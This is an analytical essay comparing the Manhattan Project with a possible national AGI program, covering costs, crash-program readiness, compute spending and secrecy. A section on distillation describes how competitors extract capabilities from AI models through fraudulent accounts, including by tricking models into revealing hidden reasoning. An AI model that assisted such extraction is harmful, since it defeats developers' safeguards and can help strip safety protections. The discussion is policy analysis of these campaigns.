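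The insurance often helped in ways nobody had planned. Workers were building K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, before anyone had a barrier that worked. The magnets at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, short-circuited and had to go back to the factory. In 1944, with both plants in trouble, Groves added a third, which used thermal diffusion. No plant alone could have made enough highly enriched uranium in time, so operators ran them in sequence, each feeding slightly richer uranium to the next. At Hanford, the first large reactor shut down within hours of reaching power because a by-product was absorbing neutrons. It recovered only because DuPont's engineers had given it about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for.

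Los Alamos had a back-up too. Its physicists had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In the summer of 1944 they confirmed that reactor-made plutonium gives off too many stray neutrons for this and would blow itself apart before much of it had split. They switched to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. A small group had been studying this method since 1943. So the physics of 1942 was a little less complete than people sometimes suggest.

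Groves also chose speed over efficiency when the bombs were nearly ready. According to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer suggested after the July 1945 test reworking the uranium from the first bomb into several implosion bombs. Groves refused because it would take time.

The management scholars Lenfle and Loch count two plutonium routes and three uranium routes in the Manhattan Project, and contrast this approach with the modern practice of fixing a plan and carrying it out in phases. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes them on the "distaste" experienced project managers show on hearing how the bomb was built.

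### Where the money went

Wellerstein gives these figures for spending up to the end of 1945:

| Site or item | Millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium separation) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
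| Total | 1,890 | |

About 80 percent of the money went on the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos. Nearly three-quarters of the total paid for construction rather than operation. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost per bomb at $5 billion in 1996 dollars, but that average spreads the whole cost of the plants over only the first few bombs.

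The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2* describes physicists who at first assumed they could do all the development and design and leave only the construction to engineers. In 1945, Oppenheimer told Congress that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after Groves took over. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20 percent a month, and according to the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project*, well over 600,000 people worked on the project at some point.

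In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein writes that Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, first guessed the bomb would cost $400 million. The government kept funding the project as the cost rose to five times that amount.

### When a problem is ready for a crash program

The same money would have achieved much less ten years earlier. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, imagine the United States devoting 40 percent of its GDP to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932. The country would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942, scientists had identified separate problems, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosives, that different teams could work on at the same time.

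Levin and Maas call this property a problem's "surface area". A field reaches the "runway" when its surface area is large enough for a Manhattan Project-scale effort to solve the problem within several years. They saw three possibilities for AGI: the field was still approaching the runway, it was already on the runway but most people hadn't realized it, or there would never be a runway because AGI would come from a single sudden insight.

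In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the first most likely. No AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion and could have funded one at that level. Training GPT-3, the most striking model of the time, had cost an estimated $12 million. Levin and Maas reasoned that someone would have been spending far more if the best-informed people in the field had seen a clear path to AGI.

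They listed six kinds of evidence to watch. By late 2026 these give a mixed answer:

- A list of sub-problems that together add up to AGI. Researchers can name weaknesses in current models, but nobody can show that fixing them would be enough.
- A known relation between resources and results. Developers now have scaling laws, which predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text. They are a much poorer guide to what the model will then be able to do.
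- Progress that depends on capital more than on rare insights. This has changed enormously. Chessen and Martell wrote in 2025 that models could cost $100 billion to train by 2027.
- Several approaches to try in parallel. Many companies are working on AI, but mostly on variations of one approach.
- Fast feedback. A computer can check a proof or a piece of software in minutes. It takes much longer to learn whether a model can run a business, or whether it is safe.
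- The behaviour of people with inside knowledge. In 2020 they were holding back, and in 2026 they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

The last item is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies also build data centres to serve customers who will pay for existing models, and both investors and governments can be wrong. Levin and Maas cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993, having badly misjudged how close it was to its goal.

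Martin and Halina objected in 2019 that nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. They cited Ron Brachman, who had directed DARPA's cognitive systems initiative and thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build a system with the competence of a three-year-old. Their objection is still largely true, but the lack of understanding has mattered less than they expected. Companies have since built models that write software and prove new theorems, mostly by scaling up and refining methods they only partly understand, much as engineers built good steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat.

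AI developers, however, face a kind of uncertainty that Groves mostly did not in 1942. His physicists told him that their estimate of the material needed for a bomb might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and he compared himself to a caterer who had to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. But he had good reason to think that some amount would work. AI developers don't know how much compute AGI would take, and they also can't be sure that any amount would be enough with current methods. A crash program can cope with not knowing the amount by building more than it may need, but that doesn't help if current methods can't produce AGI at any scale.

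### The finish line and the customer

Martin and Halina also argue that building the bomb was a tightly constrained problem with a clear test of success, whereas scientists cannot agree on how to recognize general intelligence even in animals. The directors of a national AI program could avoid this problem by choosing a narrower goal, such as a system that can do AI research without human help. That goal would be far easier to test, but it would differ from the one Congress's commission proposed, and achieving it might not bring the benefits people expect from AGI.

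The bomb also had only one customer, the Army, which wanted everything the plants could make and did not need to profit from it. DuPont built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. AI companies have to please many paying users and use a good part of their compute to serve them. Gibbons quotes two experts who point out that nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing a powerful and improvable capability to the public.

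Having one customer helped bring the experts together. Martin and Halina describe how refugees from Central Europe joined a strong generation of American physicists, and how the war let the government bring nearly all the best people into a single effort. AI researchers work for competing companies, which duplicate much of each other's work. But Martin and Halina probably overstate how far the project relied on compulsion. Most of the senior scientists at Los Alamos were civilians whom Oppenheimer had persuaded to come. A government today could also try persuasion, but it would have to compete with very large salaries, without a world war to help it recruit.

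### Spending then and now

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP, 0.4 percent, at about $122 billion a year. If the economy has grown by 5 percent since then, the figure is about $128 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects what the four largest spenders expect to invest in 2026, mainly in data centres and equipment:

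| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, as the same share of GDP today | 122–128 |
| Amazon | 220 |
| Google | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| The four companies together | 720–740 |

Each of the four companies plans to spend more this year than the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's most expensive year. Together they are spending nearly six times as much, or a little over 2 percent of GDP. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone.

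This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort. Their figures include Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States, and much of the computing equipment will run existing models for customers rather than train new ones. But even if only about a sixth of the total went into developing better models, that sixth would match the Manhattan figure. The money is also split between rival companies, whereas Groves controlled the Manhattan Project's entire budget.

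Martin and Halina's point about money is therefore out of date. In 2019 they thought that AI worldwide might receive investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they put at $30 billion in total, over several decades. Four companies now spend that much about every two weeks. Levin and Maas are also out of date in describing a crash program as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, a sum beyond the reach of private companies. Ten times Amazon's 2026 budget would be $2.2 trillion, or about 7 percent of GDP.

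A government could still spend more than the companies do, but money no longer seems to be the main obstacle. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering data-centre capacity.

Groves faced shortages like this too. Y-12 needed thousands of tons of copper for its magnets when the country had none to spare, so the Army borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. No private company could have borrowed it at any price. The strongest argument for a state AI program is probably also that it could get things companies cannot buy.

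### What a state could still add

In July 2025, Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations by the end of 2027. Floating-point operations are the basic arithmetic steps researchers count to measure training compute. Such a run would be about 500 times larger than the largest at the time of the estimate and 10,000 times larger than the one that produced GPT-4.

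The estimate comes from two calculations. The first assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with four-fifths going to hardware. It also assumes that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year and that the chips then train one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their full speed. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second projects how many AI chips the whole country would have and pools most of them. This gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip of the time, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

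The $244 billion is about 0.8 percent of GDP, which was NASA's share at the height of Apollo. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent, the first calculation would give half as much, or 6 × 10²⁸, still about 150 times the record in July 2025.

Since then the four companies have raised their combined spending to about three times the $244 billion in the calculation, without any national project. The scenario also calls for pooling the country's AI compute, which hasn't happened. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would, even with no extra money or power, give the largest project four or five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, and bring progress in scaling forward by about a year.

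A government could also help with power. The pooled cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. But energy companies were already planning to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use its priority powers under the Defense Production Act to send much of it to one place. Berg and Ho conclude that chips would run short before electricity did.

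The government could also provide land and permits. The Army took about 59,000 acres for Oak Ridge and gave some families only a few weeks to leave. Nobody is proposing such seizures for AI data centres, but the Energy Department has already chosen Oak Ridge and three of its other sites to host them, and Congress could shorten the reviews that delay power lines. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses the Army's role in protection. It says the Army's contribution was to build and guard the places where scientists worked, and that it could do the same again.

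Advocates of pooling tend to overlook the risk of relying on one approach. Groves had one budget, but he kept several routes open because he did not know which would work. A government that put most of the country's chips into one training run would have less to fall back on if the run failed or a different method turned out to be better. A pooled project could avoid this by dividing its compute among several teams, but it would then lose some of the advantage in scale that justified the merger.

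Money cannot remove every delay either. Berg and Ho point out that developers need to run smaller experiments before they risk a very large one, and each experiment takes time. They also warn that a crisis over Taiwan, which might be what prompts a national project, could cut off the supply of chips.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to an official successor to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The Energy Department leads the effort, which had by then selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications.

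The sum is about 4 percent of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and less than 1 percent of the four companies' spending in 2026. It averages about $18 million per project, which is a lot for a university laboratory but very little for a company training frontier models.

The aims also differ. Groves's parallel routes all led to the same product, whereas the 278 projects use AI to speed up research in many separate fields. The Genesis Mission isn't an attempt to build AGI, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed one. It may be a very good way to spend $5 billion on science, but it doesn't show that Washington has started a crash program for AI, and its results will provide little evidence about whether one would work.

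The legal commentary site CAFE objects mainly to the Genesis Mission's arrangement with business. The Manhattan Project built a government-owned bomb during a war that Congress had declared, whereas the Genesis Mission is building its platform with private partners, and the terms on which they may profit are still undecided. CAFE suspects that the public will bear the costs while companies keep the benefits. DuPont's one-dollar fee makes it hard to answer that complaint by citing the Manhattan Project as a precedent.

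### Other models

Chessen and Martell, who prefer Apollo as the model, would give a national program seven tasks. It would spread AI through the economy, for example through offices that help small businesses the way agricultural extension agents help farmers. It would also develop civilian uses such as health care and education, fund research outside the companies' favoured methods, study safety and security, build shared datasets, expand the energy supply and maintain diplomacy with China.

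The research task deserves more attention. Chessen and Martell worry that private money goes overwhelmingly into one type of model, the transformer, and that China might find something better. Funding neglected alternatives is very close to what Conant recommended in 1942. A government can do it without taking over any company, and it would cost far less than matching the private sector's data centres.

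Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid. The grid grew piecemeal, mostly in private hands, while people argued at length over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The comparison describes well how businesses and households are adopting AI, but it is less useful for frontier models, which a handful of companies train in a few very large data centres.

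They do accept one likeness to the Manhattan Project, which succeeded in making a bomb but not in managing what came afterwards. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group of scientists at Chicago warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb against Japan without warning, but officials went ahead anyway. An AI program could similarly meet every technical target and still leave the people who built it with little say in its use.

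Tooze made a different objection in the Financial Times in October 2026. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy and opened an age of publicly funded big science, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies at first paid for AI from their large reserves, but the race to AGI has since tied it to Wall Street. Tooze wrote that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now fuel the most dangerous technologies. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slower pace, many people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position.

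This doesn't show that a crash program for AI would fail. It could even count in favour of one, since companies that depend on lenders may have to cut back when confidence falls, whereas Groves could overspend by a factor of five and carry on. Tooze's stronger point is that AI development would be harder to stop. In his newsletter, he passes on a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Roosevelt could have cancelled it in 1943 and few Americans would have noticed. A president who halted AI development in 2026 would interrupt investment worth more than 2 percent of GDP, and shareholders would object immediately.

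## How wartime secrecy worked and leaked, and whether AI can be kept secret

The Manhattan Project's security seems to have kept its secrets from Germany and Japan. It failed badly against the Soviet Union, then an American ally, which had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by the end of 1945. Advocates of a secret national AI program therefore have to explain why theirs would do better. AI developers also have a secrecy problem that the Manhattan Project didn't, because they sell their technology to the public.

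### From a voluntary halt to closed towns

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told almost nobody, and transferred his patent to the British Navy to keep it secret. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that it might produce a chain reaction, as Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and on 22 April it published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials met secretly to discuss fission, and a secret project followed.

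Szilard had more success keeping individual results secret. He got Fermi to withhold the graphite measurement and persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. But in 1940 Soviet physicists published graphite's properties in an American journal, and an American team announced the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The foreign programs that could have used these papers apparently overlooked them, though Soviet physicists made some use of the neptunium paper three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium. The halt therefore succeeded partly through luck. Katja Grace's study of Szilard, which Hatz reviews, found that his success was limited or ambiguous, though his efforts probably helped lead to official censorship.

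Soviet scientists noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing in journals, and guessed what they were working on.

Groves added compartmentalization, the rule that people should know only what they needed for their own job. At Oak Ridge, young women watched dials and turned knobs at the electromagnetic plant without knowing they were separating uranium. Los Alamos was a partial exception because Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists needed to discuss the whole problem with one another. Groves therefore relied more on isolation there. The laboratory stood on a fenced mesa, its residents shared one postal address in Santa Fe, and censors read their letters.

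In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium. The system was voluntary and mostly worked, although a Cleveland newspaper published a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico in March 1944. Most members of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing what the money was for. Harry Truman, who became vice president in January 1945, received his first full briefing only after Roosevelt's death in April.

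### What reached Moscow

Stalin knew about the bomb years before Truman. In July 1941 a British committee finished the MAUD report, which concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. By September John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had sent Moscow a summary. In March 1943 Soviet scientists learned from espionage that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb.

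The most valuable material came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who arrived with the British mission in August 1944, passed on very detailed documents about the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist in his teens, described implosion and the purification of plutonium. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied information on the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that focus the blast inwards. None of the three knew the others were spying, so Moscow could check their reports against each other. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

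According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, most of the spies acted out of ideology. The alliance with Moscow also made spying easier to justify. Soviet officials called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease", after the American aid program, and sent them home through the same airfield as the aid. Several agencies shared the job of catching spies, and the project could not be selective about talent during the war. Its leaders also cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage.

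Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet program usually run from one to two years. Ord notes that the historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives espionage a larger role, saying that the Soviets could not have caught up within four years without it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that spying probably sped up the Soviet program, but that Moscow could probably have built a bomb within a few years unaided.

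The lower end of the range seems easier to defend, because learning about plutonium early was less useful to a country that didn't yet have the uranium to make it. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, and in 1943 the Soviets had only a couple of tonnes. The head of their program thought uranium captured in Germany in 1945 had brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

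Ord concludes that key ideas would leak from an AI project in roughly two months to two years, even if it had the security of Los Alamos. This fits the wartime cases well, since the MAUD report took about two months to reach Moscow and news of plutonium got there about two years after its discovery. Ord accepts that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including an established spy network and many sympathizers abroad, but expects spying to remain very effective. Because rivals would be close behind, he infers that projects must do safety research while they build powerful AI, rather than plan to use their lead to make it safe afterwards.

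The evidence for leaks is strong, but a leak doesn't always let a rival catch up quickly. Moscow had a detailed account of implosion in 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949. How much an AI project would lose through a leak depends on what else a rival needs to use the leaked information.

### Ideas, weights and chips

Research ideas leave a company most easily when its employees move to a competitor. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, refuses to enforce almost all agreements that bar such moves. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence laboratory and made one of ChatGPT's creators its chief scientist. A company can sue if it thinks a departing employee took secrets, but a court can't make researchers forget what they learned, such as which experiments failed. That August, Elon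 Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok model before moving to OpenAI.

AI companies also give ideas away whenever they launch a better product, because the launch shows competitors that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering, but hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, with open weights and a paper explaining its training method. In Ord's view, one of the most important atomic secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Until governments knew this, they risked spending a fortune for nothing. The Soviet program expanded immediately after Hiroshima removed that doubt.

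Weights are easier to guard because few employees need to copy them. But a model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. A thief who copied it would need only enough chips to run it.

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, lists both direct theft and distillation as Chinese methods of catching up. Public evidence of theft concerns engineering more than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying thousands of pages on Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. The case shows that an insider can take a great deal before anyone stops him, but it doesn't show that China has obtained the weights of a leading American model. A successful theft might never become public.

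Chips are AI's closest counterpart to uranium, because both are physical goods that a rival has to obtain. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This caused the Soviets difficulty, but lower-grade ore was too plentiful for the two countries to control the uranium supply for long. Soviet intelligence also learned of the policy of controlling ore, which gave Moscow evidence that its allies were working against it.

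The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes three ways around the restrictions: smuggling chips, remotely using computers in other countries, and making chips in China. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That is a small sum compared with what a company like Amazon spends, though nobody knows how many similar networks prosecutors have missed. Because smugglers have to move every chip physically, export controls can slow a rival even when some chips get through, unlike a rule against copying a file, which can't slow a rival once one copy has leaked.

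### Copying a model by questioning it

A competitor can also learn from a model by using it, and CNAS describes four ways to do this. The competitor can ask the model for large numbers of worked examples and train its own model on them. It can try to trick the model into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which many American companies hide to prevent this. It can use the stronger model to remove errors from training data. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers, which is especially useful for work that is hard to check, such as rewriting a large program in another language. Securing the weights doesn't prevent any of this, because none of these methods requires access to them.

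Distillation is also a normal technique. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells customers tools for it. The dispute is about customers who use false identities or otherwise get around a company's restrictions.

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published evidence of such campaigns. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account might not stand out among business customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google reported a campaign of more than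 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning but did not name who was behind it.

These companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, but others also find the evidence convincing. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board who studies competition with China, told the Senate there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the episode as a sign of American unease about Chinese AI, especially open models, and as a new round of technology controls. That may be a fair account of the politics even if the copying took place.

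How much the copying helps is far less clear. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek's R1 model used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training where it learned to imitate good answers. If the three companies shared the Claude material equally, each would have had about 8 to 21 times as much as R1 used. That is much more data, but not "orders of magnitude" more, as CNAS claims.

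CNAS also argues that the companies would be making a remarkable strategic error if the campaigns were not worthwhile. But at $15 per million tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost only $6 million, while a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A company might reasonably spend $6 million for a small improvement.

Measuring the gain properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and nobody outside the Chinese companies has the materials to do that. Just Security agrees that the effect is hard to measure from outside. Even Kratsios thinks the copies fall short of the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major driver of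 China's recent gains on American models. He may be right, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

The Manhattan Project never tried to sell access to a technology while keeping secret how it worked. The two experts whom Gibbons quotes on public release made this point in a 2026 Foreign Affairs article on the nuclear-AI analogy. After Hiroshima, every government knew that the bomb worked, but nobody could learn how to make explosive lenses by buying repeated demonstrations. An AI company sells the same answers that a competitor wants to collect as training data, and better answers are more useful for that purpose.

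Protecting the model can also conflict with protecting customers' privacy. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which promises not to share their prompts or Claude's answers with Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see signs of distillation there. Amazon can see more, but it has less reason to look, since it also earns money by hosting models from the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation.

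### How AI development could become more secret

Developers do not have to sell everything they build. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability, and asked them to use it to secure their software. A company could go further and keep its best model entirely for its own research. Customers would then have nothing to distill, and a rival would have to rely on spies, as the Soviets did.

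But the company would give up the revenue from that model, and a competitor might release something similar. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June, with added safeguards, so the most restrictive phase lasted about two months. A government that paid for development could remove the pressure to release, much as the Army did for DuPont. This is perhaps the best argument that a state project could keep secrets better than companies do.

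Elbaum proposes a less drastic approach, in which the Pentagon would place liaison staff in the leading companies to watch for breakthroughs and would get exclusive use of the resulting models for a while before the public did. During that period, nobody else could copy a model's capabilities by asking it questions. The plan would do nothing to stop this kind of copying, called distillation, once the model went on sale.

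Armed forces already get most of their secret equipment by adding a few secret steps to ordinary industry. A bomber, for example, needs steel, electricity and computers, none of which are secret. If the military value of AI lies mainly in secret data and in how a force uses a model, the Pentagon can protect those and let companies sell the rest. But if a single model could do the work of a weapons laboratory or a large team of hackers, keeping the final steps secret would not be enough, and the Manhattan Project's methods would look more relevant.

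### What secrecy cost the people inside

Compartmentalization sometimes slowed the project it was meant to protect. In 1941 Britain sent the MAUD report to Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee. Briggs filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Moscow received a summary of the report at about the same time as the American scientists learned of its findings.

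Richard Feynman, who supervised a computing group at Los Alamos, recalled that his technicians solved three problems in nine months while nobody would tell them what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They had also found better methods, which Feynman attributed to their finally knowing what they were doing. He also recalled that workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium solution without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction.

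Secrecy also limited what scientists could object to. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved atomic policy for a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because some of the best early thinking about atomic weapons came from scientists such as Niels Bohr. Officials could have asked for written advice and remained free to ignore it.

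On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 other members of the project signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had seen the surrender terms in full and refused them, and to consider the arms race that might follow. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. The signatories could not legally take it to the press, so they sent it through official channels, and it never reached the president. Ord and Belfield blame James Byrnes, the secretary of state, but Groves also held it for about a week. After the war, the Army used its secrecy rules to stop Szilard from publishing it. According to Ord, Groves fired many of the people who had signed.

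The petition might have changed nothing even if Truman had read it. In June a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, had looked for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender and reluctantly decided there wasn't one. So officials heard from scientists, but only from those they had chosen. Neither the public nor most of Congress knew there was a decision to argue about.

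The same conflict has already appeared in AI companies, without any government project. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, warn that secrecy in AI policy could severely damage deliberation within organizations and the trust countries need to cooperate. In a classified project, an employee who spoke out could face prison as well as a lawsuit.

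### Whether secrecy protects mistakes about a rival

Belfield worries that experts on AI risk will support a crash program because they wrongly believe China is close to AGI. Secrecy makes such a mistake harder to correct. People with contrary evidence may not be free to share it, and outsiders cannot check the official estimate. Insiders may keep quiet for fear of losing their clearances and therefore their careers. They may also enjoy belonging to a small group that knows what is really going on.

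Belfield relies mainly on the account of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s and had access to secret estimates of Soviet missiles. Ellsberg later wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing". He and his colleagues trusted the estimates because they were secret, and spent years on a threat that didn't exist. The 1961 estimate that corrected the error was classified above Top Secret, which helped the myth survive among people who weren't cleared to see it.

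Secrecy doesn't explain everything in Belfield's examples, though. Joseph Rotblat was the one scientist who resigned on learning that there was no German bomb to deter. A reader replied that everyone else at Los Alamos had access to the information he relied on, so the others could have left too but stayed for other reasons. And good evidence about Soviet missiles finally came from a satellite program that was itself secret.

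Belfield accepts that some secrecy is justified, because some knowledge would be dangerous in an opponent's hands. The argument applies to AI with some force. Kratsios warned that people who distill American models can deliberately strip out their safety protections. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, withdrawing its weights would not undo the harm once thousands of people had downloaded them.

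But a government could keep a dangerous model's weights secret and still let critics examine its evidence about China. Some of that evidence might come from spies, and publishing it could expose them. Eisenhower had the same problem with the U-2. A president worried about Chinese AI could show the public more than Eisenhower could, because several leading Chinese companies release their models' weights and anyone with enough compute can test those models.

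## How fear of a German bomb started the project and outlived the threat

Most of the scientists who built the American bomb joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German one. By the middle of 1942, German officials had decided against a full program, which left Germany unable to make much use of the secrets the Manhattan Project kept from it. American investigators found convincing evidence of that decision in November 1944, but work at Los Alamos continued, and the first test followed in July 1945.

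### What the scientists knew

Much of the early evidence about Germany was public. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and in June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed in a scientific journal whether nuclear energy could be put to practical use. He repeated the argument in a newspaper that August.

The same summer, Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, described a chain reaction in uranium as almost certain to come soon and a bomb as "much less certain". He wrote that a bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph, where he reported that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of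 a senior German diplomat was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. These facts suggested that somebody in the German government was interested in uranium, but did not show that anyone had decided to build a bomb.

Einstein's letter asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help find money for university laboratories. Belfield's timeline in *Are you really in a race?* overstates this as a call for a Manhattan Project. Roosevelt set up a small committee, and the first federal grant was $6,000 for uranium oxide. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, cites Groves's estimate that the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission by November 1941. So American scientists feared a German bomb for more than two years before their government started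 a crash program.

The fear became urgent in 1942. On 9 March, Bush told Roosevelt in *Bush-FDR Letter* (1942) that the United States might already be in a race with its enemies. Two days later, Roosevelt answered in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942) that time was "very much of the essence".

Houghton argues that American progress helped cause the alarm. In the first half of 1942, new calculations showed that a bomb would need less material than physicists had thought and explode with at least three times the force. If the Americans could build a bomb, the Germans presumably could too. On 22 June Arthur Compton, the physicist supervising the early design work, wrote to Bush about plutonium, warning that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bomb was due.

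Compton was assuming a German head start, which American scientists put at anywhere from six months to three years. They believed Germany was ahead because it controlled uranium from Czechoslovakia and Belgium and had captured Europe's only working heavy water plant, in Norway. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest physicists alive. He had turned down repeated job offers while touring American universities in the summer of 1939, and his hosts concluded that he meant to serve his country.

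Some of the evidence was much weaker than this. Szilard passed on a third-hand report from Switzerland that the Germans had already achieved a chain reaction, which they never did. Some scientists on the project became convinced that Hitler would drop radioactive material on Chicago on Christmas Day 1942, and a few sent their families to the countryside.

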